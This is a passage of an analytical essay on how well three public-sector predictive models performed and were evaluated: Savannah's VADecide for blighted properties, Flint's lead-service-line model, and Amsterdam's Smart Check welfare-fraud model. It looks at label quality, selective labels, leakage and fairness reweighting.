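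Some of the 192 surveyed properties might also have been among the 300 that officials labelled, in which case VADecide would have trained on a few of the answers. This is unlikely to matter much. If the team had picked the 300 at random from all the candidates, about 11 of the 192 would have been among them, and VADecide would still have found at least 109 of the other 181.

Which list is more useful depends on how many properties the city can handle. A city cannot acquire 1,000 properties from a list of 377, so higher recall is useful even at the same lift. But Savannah acquired six properties in 2025. At that rate either list would last for decades, and the city would do better with a short list on which nearly every property was a good candidate.

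### Other differences between the models

Even if VADecide ranked properties better, the officials' labels may not have been the reason, because VADecide also used code violations as an input and the simple model did not. The violation data could also have made VADecide look better than it was. For example, if a surveyor reports a caved-in roof and the city then issues a violation, a model given that violation will seem to predict the survey result when its input already contains it. This problem, called leakage, would favour only VADecide. Whether it occurred depends on the dates of the survey and the violation records.

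The number of flags could also have differed for reasons unrelated to the officials' judgement. Random forests tend to give higher scores when more of their training examples are positive. If half of the officials' labels were VAD, for instance, but only a tenth of parcels had a violation, a forest trained on the officials' labels would put many more parcels above a threshold of 0.5. Uncertainty sampling could push the share of VAD labels towards half, because it favours parcels with roughly even odds of being VAD. Raising VADecide's threshold would have shortened its list without changing what it had learned from the officials.

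The survey was also not fully independent of VADecide, because the housing department carried it out and supplied most of the expertise behind VADecide. Tara Hicks, one of the paper's two co-authors from the department, helped develop the 1K-in-10 programme and oversees it, according to her speaker biography, *Tara Hicks*. If the department counts an overgrown lot with an absent owner as VAD but code inspectors treat it as a minor matter, the survey and the officials' labels will both include such lots, while the violation records will mostly omit them. VADecide will then match the survey better than the simple model does, even if an outside inspector would call the two models' lists equally good.

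If VADecide has learned the department's standard, it is still useful, because the same department decides which properties to pursue. But the survey then partly measures how well VADecide matches the department's judgment, which is a weaker finding than that it identifies the true condition of buildings.

### Evidence from outside the housing department

Liang and colleagues have two other pieces of evidence: VADecide's list agrees with postal vacancy data, and its properties are spread across more of the city.

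The postal data are valuable because mail carriers have no connection with the housing department, but the data measure vacancy rather than the condition of a house. A carrier can report that nobody has collected the mail for months, but not that the roof is failing. The data can therefore miss a dangerous house where a family still lives and include a sound one that is waiting for a buyer. Without making this distinction, the announcement for the *Georgia Smart Communities Challenge Final Presentation* (2021), where the team presented the project to the public, describes about 4,286 vacant dwellings in the Savannah metropolitan area as "likely blighted and abandoned".

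List length also affects this comparison. A random list of 1,309 properties would include about three and a half times as many postal vacancies as a random list of 377. Showing that VADecide agrees better with the postal data would require comparing lists of equal length or calculating the lift for each.

The same is true of the geographic spread, since 1,309 properties will nearly always cover more neighbourhoods than 377. A wider spread in VADecide's top 377 would be more interesting. A model trained on violation records may overlook decay in neighbourhoods whose residents rarely call 311. If VADecide's top 377 included more properties in those neighbourhoods, and inspectors confirmed them, that would be good evidence that hand labels had reduced the bias. Without that confirmation, a wider spread would be weak evidence, because a random list would also be spread across the city.

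### Dependence on unpaid tax

The paper considers a model less robust if it relies on a single variable to find properties. Yet 99.8% of the land and 98.2% of the structures that VADecide flagged were tax delinquent. Only about 16 of the 1,309 flagged properties had owners who were up to date on their taxes.

A house with no roof will almost never appear on VADecide's list if its owner pays the tax on time. VADecide missed 72 of the 192 surveyed properties, and it would be useful to know how many of those had no tax debt. If most had none, the city could find many of the missed properties at little cost by having someone separately review properties with serious violations and no tax debt.

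These percentages suggest that VADecide depends on unpaid tax, but they don't prove it. If 95% of all 5,372 candidates were tax delinquent, a rate of 99% among the flagged ones would be unremarkable. Unpaid tax may also coincide with other signs of decay, so the model might pick out nearly the same properties without it. One test is to shuffle the tax column, so that each parcel gets another parcel's tax history, and count how many flags change. Another is to retrain the model without the tax data and see how many surveyed properties it still finds.

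A simpler check would be to compare VADecide with a list of tax debtors. The 1,404 properties with at least three years of unpaid tax in 2019 would make a list about as long as VADecide's, and anyone with access to the tax records could produce it in a few minutes. If it contained 120 of the surveyed properties, the interviews, labels and random forest would have added little. VADecide may well do better, since it can use other records to leave out well-kept houses whose owners have fallen behind on tax. This comparison is more important than the one with the simple model because a busy housing department would otherwise use the tax list.

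Heavy dependence on tax data would also make the model sensitive to changes in tax collection. If the county offered payment plans to everyone in arrears, hundreds of properties might drop off the list even though the buildings hadn't changed. The project outline in Friendly Cities includes a robustness check with 2021 data. Such a check can show whether the model works in a different year, but a model that relied on unpaid tax in both years could still pass.

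### Why the city could manage without the model

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Savannah did not adopt VADecide for the long term. The team gave its final public presentation in October 2021. Four years later, city staff presented their candidates in Cuyler-Brownville to the council with slides that mention no predictive model.

This doesn't show that VADecide was inaccurate. The city was working in one neighbourhood, so staff could review the 173 properties that met its written criteria one at a time and take account of recent changes. The city listed 55 potential acquisitions there and set four apart because repairs were under way. A model that relied on tax and violation records would probably have kept those four on its list, because repairs don't clear a tax debt. A classifier would save more time if the city wanted to search all 5,372 candidates at once.

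A score is also of little use in the later stages of an acquisition. In March 2026 city staff asked the council to approve condemnation proceedings, the legal process for taking a property by eminent domain, against 2308 Florance Street in Cuyler-Brownville. According to the City of Savannah's *Resolutions Authorizing the City Manager to Initiate Condemnation Proceedings to Remedy Blight* (2026), the city found that this one property was uninhabitable, unsafe and abandoned, was the site of repeated illegal activity, and had been below the city's maintenance standards for at least a year. The city also found that it was conducive to crime, ill health and the spread of disease.

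If the city uses eminent domain, a state court must decide whether the acquisition is warranted, and the city must pay the independently appraised market value. A prediction that the property has a 90% chance of being VAD does not establish that the acquisition is warranted or what the property is worth. Staff would still have to assemble the evidence, as they would for a property they found by driving past it.

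1K-in-10 funds Florance Street, so VADecide would have fed into this process. The model could have helped only with the first step, deciding where to look.

### Testing the labels on their own

To isolate the effect of the officials' labels, an analyst would need to change the labels and nothing else. Three models would be enough:

| Model | Training labels | Code violations as an input |
|---|---|---|
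| Simple model | Code violations | No |
| New model | Officials' labels | No |
| VADecide | Officials' labels | Yes |

Comparing the simple model with the new model would show what the labels contributed, and comparing the new model with VADecide would show what the violation data contributed. All three should train on the same 300 parcels so that none benefits from extra examples.

Each model should then flag the same number of properties, say 500. Because the lists are the same length, the one with more VAD properties has higher precision and higher recall, so the analyst can tell which model is better without knowing how many VAD properties the city has.

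Inspectors from outside the housing department should visit the properties without knowing which model flagged them. They can visit only the properties that one model flagged and the other did not, because properties on both lists count equally for both models. Suppose the simple model and the new model flag 200 of the same properties, and each flags 300 that the other does not. Inspectors visit 100 chosen at random from each group of 300 and find 30 VAD properties in the simple model's group and 45 in the new model's. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so 200 visits are just enough to detect an advantage of this size. By comparison, the city's survey covered 890 parcels.

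The city would also want to know how many VAD properties both models miss. To estimate this, inspectors could visit a random sample of the 4,572 properties in this example that neither model flagged. If 10 out of 100 turned out to be VAD, that would suggest both models missed roughly 450, though with a sample of 100 the true number could be half that or nearly twice as many.

Ideally, the models would make their predictions before anyone visits the properties. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did something similar with models that help it prioritize tenants facing eviction for rental assistance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how researchers used data from January 2012 to August 2023 to predict which tenants would need homelessness services within 12 months. They then tested the models in "shadow mode", where a model scores new cases but staff do not act on the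 scores. They did this partly to guard against leakage, because a model cannot use events that have not happened yet.

Savannah had no field test of this kind, but the team could have run one without the city adopting the model. It could have stored the scores, let the department carry on as usual, and sent inspectors to a sample of properties a few months later. Photographs may now make such a test cheaper. Two cities are using cameras and AI that interprets images to track problems ranging from abandoned cars to code violations, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*. People judging the photographs without seeing the models' scores could check many more properties in a day than an inspector can visit, although a photograph taken from the street will not show whether anyone lives inside.

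## Flint: finding lead pipes with and without the model

Savannah could test its model against a survey of 890 parcels. Flint, Michigan, eventually dug up the water pipes at about 32,000 addresses, so its classifier's predictions can be compared with the pipes found across most of the city. Flint also stopped using the classifier in 2018 and resumed in 2019, so the year without it can be compared with the years before and after.

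In April 2014 Flint's state-appointed emergency manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River. Officials did not treat the water properly, so it corroded the service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the water main. Lead leached into the tap water. In 2016 the city began a programme called FAST Start to replace service lines that contained lead or galvanized steel, but nobody knew which homes had them.

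Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018), in *ActiveRemediation*, describe the model they built to find these hazardous lines among the city's 55,893 parcels. Mistakes were expensive. Contractors received about $5,000 for replacing a line and about $2,500 for digging one up only to find copper. The city's records consisted of more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement and a set of annotated maps. Once crews had uncovered several thousand lines, the team could check the records:

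| City record | Homes checked | Copper throughout | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,489 | 1,115 | 75% |
| Copper/lead | 1,076 | 109 | 10% |
| Galvanized or other | 2,094 | 113 | 5% |
| Lead | 84 | 24 | 29% |
| Unknown | 2,034 | 152 | 7% |

Records of copper were wrong at a quarter of those homes, usually because the section under the street was lead. Surprisingly, homes with no record had problem pipes more often than homes recorded as lead, although only 84 homes had a record of lead. A classifier can learn patterns like this, so the team kept the records as an input. The percentages don't apply to the whole city, because crews had gone to many of these homes expecting to find lead.

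### How the algorithm chooses where to dig

ActiveRemediation repeats four steps until the money runs out:

1. A statistical model estimates the chance that each unchecked home has a hazardous line.
2. An inspection rule selects homes where a crew will uncover the pipe cheaply, without replacing it.
3. The model retrains on what the inspections found, and a replacement rule sends full crews to the homes with the highest estimated chance.
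4. The model retrains on what those crews found, and the next round begins.

The statistical model has two layers. The first, XGBoost, builds decision trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the trees before it. Savannah's random forest instead builds its trees independently. The most useful inputs were a home's age, value and location. The second layer adjusts the estimates by voting precinct. If crews have uncovered only four lines in a precinct and all four were lead, the precinct's estimate rises a little above the citywide figure. After 400 lines, the precinct's own results largely determine its estimate.

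The inspections use a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out through a hose. One inspection costs about $250, a tenth of the price of a wasted dig. Inspecting a home before sending a replacement crew therefore saves money on average if the chance of finding copper is above 10%. The crew should go straight to a home with a 98% chance of lead.

Inspections save money on individual digs, and they also provide data for estimating how many pipes the city must replace. In the autumn of 2016, crews found lead at 165 of the first 171 homes in the main programme, and the team forecast that the city would need 20,600 to 37,100 replacements. The final count was about 13,000. Part of the gap probably comes from empty homes, but the early data also came from three neighbourhoods that officials had chosen partly because tests there had found high lead levels. This is the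 selective-labels problem, and sending crews only to the homes with the highest predicted chance of lead will make it worse.

The inspection rule therefore has to include some homes that are unlikely to have hazardous lines. A simple rule would choose, say, 30% of the homes at random and the rest by highest score. The team preferred importance-weighted active learning, which also chooses at random but is more likely to choose homes where the model's prediction is uncertain. In simulations, it concentrated on homes with roughly a 70% chance of a hazardous line. Inspecting these homes provides useful data for improving the model, and their risk is high enough to put them next in line for a replacement crew.

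City officials gave the team wide discretion over the hydrovac inspections early on. They gave it less influence over which homes got replacements, because those decisions were harder politically and logistically. The good results of 2016 and 2017 were therefore partly due to the officials' choices. The method has since spread beyond Flint. The federal environmental regulator, EPA (2025), describes predictive models for lead lines as working in the same way, with new information fed back into the model.

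### What a label means when someone has seen the pipe

In Flint, a label records what a worker saw after uncovering the pipe, whereas in Savannah it recorded an official's judgement of a spreadsheet row. Two workers looking at the same pipe should nearly always agree, and anyone who doubts the label can dig again. The label also adds a fact that the model could not have derived from the records.

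Even so, the label describes only the part of the pipe that the worker can see. Some lines in Flint were copper at the curb and copper in the basement, with a piece of lead or steel spliced in between. In a letter to the state, Mayor Weaver (2018) listed six addresses where workers had found such splices that year. A hydrovac hole is only 12 to 18 inches across, and the soil at its sides can cave in and cover the pipe. The mayor ordered crews to return to conventional digging, which would expose ten feet of pipe.

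By the time of the letter, hydrovac crews had recorded copper at 873 homes in 2018. Even if all six splices had been at these homes, the error rate would have been 0.7%, though nobody had dug up most of the others to check. The state objected to the change because of cost. According to Municipal Sewer & Water's *State Seeks Reason for Hydroexcavation Stoppage in Flint* (2018), a conventional dig cost $1,660 on average and a hydrovac inspection $228.

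Both sides had a point, because the labels had two uses. Seven labels with a few errors are far more useful for training a model than one perfect label at the same price. But a single error is serious for a family wrongly told that its pipe is safe, because they may stop using a water filter. Flint could have kept using the hydrovac to decide where to dig first, and dug a longer trench before declaring any line safe.

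### How accurate the model was

Abernethy and colleagues report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of nearly 0.92. This means that, given a randomly chosen home with a hazardous line and another with a safe line, the model gives the hazardous one the higher score about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of these pairs are easy to rank, such as a 1930s house and one from 2005, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that the model can tell which of two neighbouring houses of the same age has the hazardous line.

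The paper also reports a true positive rate (recall) of 97%, but elsewhere it gives a false-negative rate of 27%, which would mean a recall of 73%. The paper probably swapped its false-negative rate with its false-positive rate, which it gives as 3%. Its other figures, an overall accuracy of 91.6% and 81% of homes flagged, match a model that caught 97% of hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27% of safe ones, given that about 78% of the test homes were hazardous.

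The model found 97% of hazardous lines by flagging 81% of homes, a lift of only 1.2 over choosing homes at random. Even a perfect model would have had a lift of 1.3, because 78% of the homes in the set had hazardous lines. The test was also fairly easy if the team chose the test homes at random, as the paper says, because a model can do well on a house whose next-door neighbour is in its training data. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020) later wrote in *Getting the Lead Out* that they kept whole neighbourhoods out of the training data to avoid this.

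The estimated savings of about $10 million come from a simulation. The team took the 6,506 homes where crews had already identified the pipe and let the algorithm choose the order of visits. Only 2% of its replacement visits found safe pipes, compared with 18.8% of the crews' actual visits. The cost per replaced line would have fallen from $5,818 to $5,196, saving $11 million over 18,000 replacements. But Flint turned out to have about 13,000 hazardous lines, which would cut the savings to $8 million. The simulation also ignored the time crews would spend driving between scattered homes.

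### The year without the model

By the end of 2017, crews had inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of about 70%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The researchers often quote a rate of about 80%, which counts only the visits where crews intended to replace a line.

The city then hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, for $5 million to run the programme. From January to mid-December 2018, crews explored 10,531 properties and found hazardous lines at 1,567, a hit rate of about 15%.

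The city seems to have stopped using the model during a bad handover. AECOM's contract was supposed to start in October 2017, but the parties did not sign it until 28 December, after the previous managers had left. Alan Wong, AECOM's project manager, told Route Fifty that his company had received only a "heat map" of the city. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, said his team had offered a score for every address, and that Wong had answered none of the five emails Schwartz sent between January and May. In August, Bridge Michigan's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes dangerous lead pipes* reported a sworn statement in which Wong said he knew of no algorithm that could reliably predict the material of buried pipes, although an appendix to the statement included a map based on the team's predictions.

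In Flint the whole programme overrode the model, whereas restaurant inspectors could each depart from a ranking. This also made the model easier to evaluate, because AECOM dug in neighbourhoods where crews following the scores would rarely have gone, and so tested predictions that would otherwise have gone unchecked.

The excavation results supported the model's ranking. Between January and August, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward, where the model predicted little lead, and found 46 hazardous lines (4%). In the Fifth Ward, where it predicted the most, they dug at only 163 homes and found 156 hazardous lines (96%).

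The predicted probabilities were less accurate. In the five voting precincts where AECOM dug most, Webb and colleagues' model had predicted about 300 hazardous lines across 1,565 digs, but crews found about 130. In the five precincts with the highest predictions, it had predicted 63 across only 74 digs, and crews found hazardous lines at nearly all 74 homes. The model overestimated the risk in the safest areas and slightly underestimated it in the worst ones. These errors matter for a budget forecast but hardly affect the order in which crews should visit neighbourhoods.

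### Why the hit rate fell

The most innocent explanation is that crews had already found most of the lead. Wong argued that the programme was moving into newer parts of the city, where one would expect less lead. In a talk covered by BigDATAwire's *How Data Science Is Fighting the Flint Water Crisis* (2020), Jared Webb, another of the developers, raised the same possibility but said the real problem was that the city had stopped using the model.

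Flint inspected its last service line in August 2026, which makes it possible to estimate the hit rate of random digging. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* gives the state's totals of about 31,930 addresses excavated and 12,980 hazardous lines found, with 11,600 lead lines replaced and 1,380 cut and capped. The other 18,950 lines were copper throughout. Subtracting the homes that crews had dealt with by the end of 2017 leaves 23,097 addresses, of which 6,752 had hazardous lines. A crew choosing from these addresses at random in 2018 would have had a hit rate of about 29%.

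The 29% estimate is rough because it combines a journalist's count for 2017 with the state's count for 2026, and the list of eligible homes grew from about 28,400 to 31,758 in between. It may be too high, since more than half of the addresses excavated after October 2020 had hazardous lines, and some of those addresses may not have been on the city's list in 2018. The same subtraction using totals from October 2020 gives 20%. By then the city had excavated at 26,106 homes and found 9,736 hazardous lines, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020). The 20% is probably too low, because AECOM's own digs make up more than half of the homes in the calculation.

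| How the city might have chosen 10,531 addresses in 2018 | Hazardous lines found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| With perfect knowledge | 6,752 | 64% |
| At random | 2,100 to 3,100 | 20% to 29% |
| As it actually did | 1,567 | 15% |

Dropping the model explains only part of the fall in the hit rate from 70% to 15%. Crews had already found much of the lead by 2018, and no method could have kept the rate at 70% over that many digs. But the earlier, easier finds can't explain why the city did worse than random selection would have. Thousands of hazardous lines remained, and AECOM was mostly digging elsewhere.

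Political orders explain more of the low hit rate. The mayor asked AECOM to work in every ward, and Wong said the administration "did not want to have to explain to a councilperson" why a district had no work. AECOM drew up ten zones across the city and initially assigned 600 addresses in each. Later the mayor told crews to excavate every house on a selected block, even those the model had scored as probably safe. Both orders lower the hit rate towards what random selection would achieve, but not obviously below it. They also did not require the city to dig seven times as often in the Second Ward as in the Fifth.

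Restrictions on digging may account for some of that imbalance. Michigan DEQ, the state's environmental department, had limited work in an area it called the Archeological Zone. In 2019 the city paused work in the ward with the highest predicted hit rate until it could hire an archaeologist, according to *MLive*, a summary of a local news report written by BlueConduit, the company where Webb was chief data scientist. If the same restriction kept crews out of the oldest neighbourhoods in 2018, it would also have limited a programme that followed the model.

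The change in digging method is the weakest explanation for the low hit rate. The city was still praising the hydrovac as faster and cheaper in April 2018 (City of Flint, 2018), and the mayor gave it up only around the middle of the year. Webb and colleagues report a hit rate below 20% in every month of 2018, both before and after the switch. A conventional dig also exposes more pipe, so if anything it should have found slightly more lead.

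The city returned to the model because of a lawsuit that residents and campaign groups had brought against it and the state in 2016. The parties settled in 2017. In early 2019 they amended the settlement, and the court ordered the city to finish a priority list drawn from the model before digging anywhere else. Webb and colleagues report that the hit rate then nearly returned to its earlier level. They were assessing their own model, but other totals support at least a partial recovery. NRDC's *Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019), from one of the groups that sued, reports about 21,000 digs and 8,000 hazardous lines by March 2019. Subtracting these from the court's totals for October 2020 leaves about 1,740 hazardous lines in 5,100 digs, or 34%. That is more than double the 2018 rate, even though the priority list had only 4,000 to 4,500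 addresses, so some of those digs must have been at other homes.

By 2019, however, the model could also learn from more than 10,000 digs made during the year AECOM ignored it, most of them in areas with little lead. Those digs were very expensive, but they made the sample more representative, which probably improved the model.

### Residents who did not want to be skipped

The mayor departed from the model mainly because residents objected to being skipped, not because of its accuracy. When the programme began, she told Route Fifty, people would say, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." A resident whose house is skipped still doesn't know what the pipe is made of. Wong said that the city would have had to ask people to trust a computer model, and that they would not. Their distrust was reasonable, because officials had wrongly assured them before that their water was safe.

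A better model would not have resolved this objection. Even if its predictions were perfectly calibrated, one in fifty families in houses given a 2% chance of a hazardous line would still be drinking through one. In a letter to the state, Wheeler (2018) argued for the city that missing even one house would defeat the purpose of the settlement. Meeting that standard requires checking every line, however low its score.

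Even if a city plans to check every house, it still has to decide which to check first. Schwartz supported checking every line, as he explained in Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*, and wanted the model to set the order. Under the 2019 agreement, the homes likely to have lead pipes came first, followed by all the rest. If the city had done this in 2018, many more Fifth Ward residents would have had their lead pipes removed that year, though Second Ward residents would have waited longer for reassurance.

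The decision to check everyone also changes what the model is worth. Webb and colleagues calculate the cost of replacing *N* lines at a hit rate *r*, using $3,000 for a dig that finds copper:

*C* = 5,000*N* + 3,000*N*(1/*r* − 1)

At a hit rate of 70%, this comes to about $6,300 per replaced line, and at 15%, to $22,000. These figures assume that the city stops once it has replaced *N* lines. If it eventually digs up every line, it pays for every copper dig, and the order makes little difference to the total cost. The model's main benefit is then that people spend fewer months drinking from lead pipes.

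In 2020 the city wanted to skip homes that the model had not ruled out. It refused to dig at nearly all of 180 homes in two neighbourhoods, University Park and Smith Village, because its records indicated recent construction and copper pipes. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of them. Crews had already dug at eight homes there and found three hazardous lines. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ordered the city to do the work, holding that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority" and did not excuse the city from digging.

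Even a sensible order for replacing pipes is hard on the households that come last. The 2017 settlement set a target of finishing by 2020, but the work took until 2026, so a family with a lead pipe and a low score could have waited nine years. Other families waited unnecessarily. CBS News' *Flint's still-unfinished lead pipe replacement* describes Jeffrey Bell, who watched crews replace his neighbours' pipes while his elderly mother kept buying bottled water and calling the city. Someone eventually called back to say her line was fine. According to city records, a crew had checked it in 2017, but the Bells did not know.

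## Amsterdam: a welfare-fraud model trained on caseworkers' investigations

Amsterdam's welfare department built Smart Check, a model that picked out benefit applications for investigation. Crews in Flint could check their model's predictions by digging up pipes, but the department had no such check. It took its training labels from caseworkers' conclusions in earlier investigations, so training treated any mistakes in those conclusions as correct answers.

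The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, tried it on live applications in 2023 and stopped using it that November. Much of the public evidence comes from an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists the model and its documentation, but European privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records. Officials therefore ran the journalists' tests on those records and sent back totals for each group, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

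### What the model predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for money. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city (Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republication of the MIT Technology Review article).

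Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first reading. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a broader category than fraud. An applicant who forgot to list a savings account might well be worth investigating.

The model used 15 variables, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid variables such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so an employee can see, for example, how much the number of addresses raised a particular score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement.

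### How the labels carried over earlier choices

The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations. Applicants whom caseworkers had never investigated were missing, which is the selective-labels problem again. In Amsterdam it can distort a model in a surprising direction, as an invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a real error | 50 | 50 |
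| Investigations | 200 | 50 |
| Errors found | 40 | 30 |
| Errors found per applicant | 4% | 3% |
| Errors found per investigation | 20% | 60% |

The two groups make errors equally often, but caseworkers investigate group A on weak suspicion and group B only on strong evidence, so counting the errors found makes group A look worse. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns that checking one group more often uncovers more violations in it and gives a distorted picture of the group. But a model trained only on investigated files learns from the last row of the table, and it will rate group B as riskier. Caseworkers' excessive suspicion of one group can therefore make the model overestimate the risk of the other.

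The labels also depended on what caseworkers counted as an error. An investigation could end in a rejection, a lower benefit or a request to correct the paperwork, and the city admitted that deciding which of these made a file "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the 3,400 training files had the label, although Bodaar's figures suggest that most investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Either the label covered more than wrongdoing, or the training files were not typical.

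Savannah's officials made labels specifically for training and could discuss the ones that conflicted, but Amsterdam's caseworkers had closed their files before anyone thought of training a model on them. A caseworker who treated every missing bank statement as serious was applying her own standard for her own purposes, and the model could not distinguish her files from those of a more lenient colleague.

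### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city tested the first version on applications from the previous year. Human experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
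| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the measures in the first three rows, but Dutch applicants worse on the one in the last row, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the false positive share (the second row) to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

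The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the opposite of the model's bias.

This reversal matches the example of groups A and B. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on thinner evidence, more of those investigations would have found nothing wrong, and the model would have learned to treat Dutch applicants as low-risk. The percentages in the table fit this explanation, since they imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data were labelled investigation-worthy, compared with 60% of the others. But the percentages would be the same if the groups' error rates really differed, or if caseworkers judged foreigners' paperwork more harshly, and we can't tell from the labels alone which explanation is correct.

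### Correcting the model by reweighting

The city's remedy was to reweight the training data, which means making some files count for more than others when the model learns. Suppose there are 1,000 past investigations, 600 of applicants with a Western nationality and 400 of applicants with a non-Western one. Caseworkers labelled 300 in each group investigation-worthy, which is 50% of the Western group and 75% of the non-Western group. Across both groups the share is 60%. A common formula picks weights that bring each group to that overall share:

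| Files | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Western, not worthy | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |

After weighting, 360 of 600 Western files and 240 of 400 non-Western files are worthy, or 60% of each. A mistake on a file with a weight of 1.6 counts twice as much in training as a mistake on a file with a weight of 0.8. The model doesn't use nationality, but it does use variables correlated with it. If non-Western applicants tend to have more addresses on file, for example, the model will now add fewer points for extra addresses.

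Reweighting does not correct any individual label. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled 50 of the 300 non-Western files as worthy, all 300 would get a weight of 0.8, including the 250 that were right. Reweighting also adds no information about people whom caseworkers never investigated. It removes the whole difference between the groups, whether it came from prejudice or real errors.

It worked by the city's chosen measure, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap, which the city had not tested for, also widened.

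Some of this gap was unavoidable. The false positive share is the flag rate multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong, which for non-Dutch applicants was 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%. To match the Dutch figure of 13.7% while still flagging 53% of non-Dutch applicants, the model would have to be wrong on only 26% of those flags, compared with 40% of its flags for Dutch applicants. It could instead flag fewer non-Dutch applicants, but if the labels are right, it would then miss more real errors among them.

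### The argument over whether to use it

Smart Check's makers presented it as a way to protect applicants from debt, since people who receive more welfare than they are entitled to must pay it back, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). The city forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection, save €2.4 million a year, and reduce the number of people investigated. In *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, officials wrote that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

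In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city to stop the project. It objected to the use of birth year as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control, according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It also considered it disproportionate to process every applicant's personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

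Removing variables addressed only the complaint about discrimination. Even a perfectly accurate model would have processed the data of the 97% of applicants who were not committing fraud. The elected city council had little say in the pilot because its members learned of it only in the month it was due to begin.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, argued that reweighting by nationality could hide unfairness within each group. If there were equal numbers of migrant men and women, and a model wrongly flagged 2% of the men and 18% of the women, the average for migrants would be 10%, which would look fair if the rate for Dutch applicants were also 10%. Correcting for sex as well could still leave unfairness by age, parenthood or neighbourhood, and each further division leaves fewer people on whom to test the model.

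Outside opinion remains split on whether governments should profile welfare recipients. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch NGO that audits government models, would allow it under strict conditions. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms and to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Weerts considers metrics and technical fixes insufficient on their own, and told Cursor that one can really establish discrimination only after it has happened (*Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*). If she is right, a city has to try such a model on real applicants to find out whether it is safe.

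### The live pilot

The pilot lasted three to five months in 2023, depending on the source. The register gives April to July, openresearch.amsterdam April to August, and Lighthouse Reports June to August. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

When the model flagged an application, an enforcement employee first checked whether it was worth investigating, according to the Algorithm Register. If so, a second employee investigated, and a third, from the income department, made the final decision. The city wrote instructions warning staff against trusting the model too much and trained them to use its information. Income staff handled the applications that the model had not flagged and could still refer them to enforcement.

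These safeguards were better suited to catching wrong flags than missed cases. Someone in enforcement looked again at every flagged file, while an unflagged file got a second look only if someone on the income staff noticed something. The employee doing the first check also knew that the model had picked the file, so that check was not blind.

The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and the applications it flagged were barely more likely to merit investigation than those caseworkers flagged. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants. In the first test, men and non-Dutch applicants had been the ones wrongly flagged more often.

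The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model biased and ineffective. More investigations with an almost unchanged success rate would mean more false positives, so the two accounts cannot both be right if they describe the same comparison. The journalists published their figures and the city's summary has none, which is a reason to give the journalists' account more weight.

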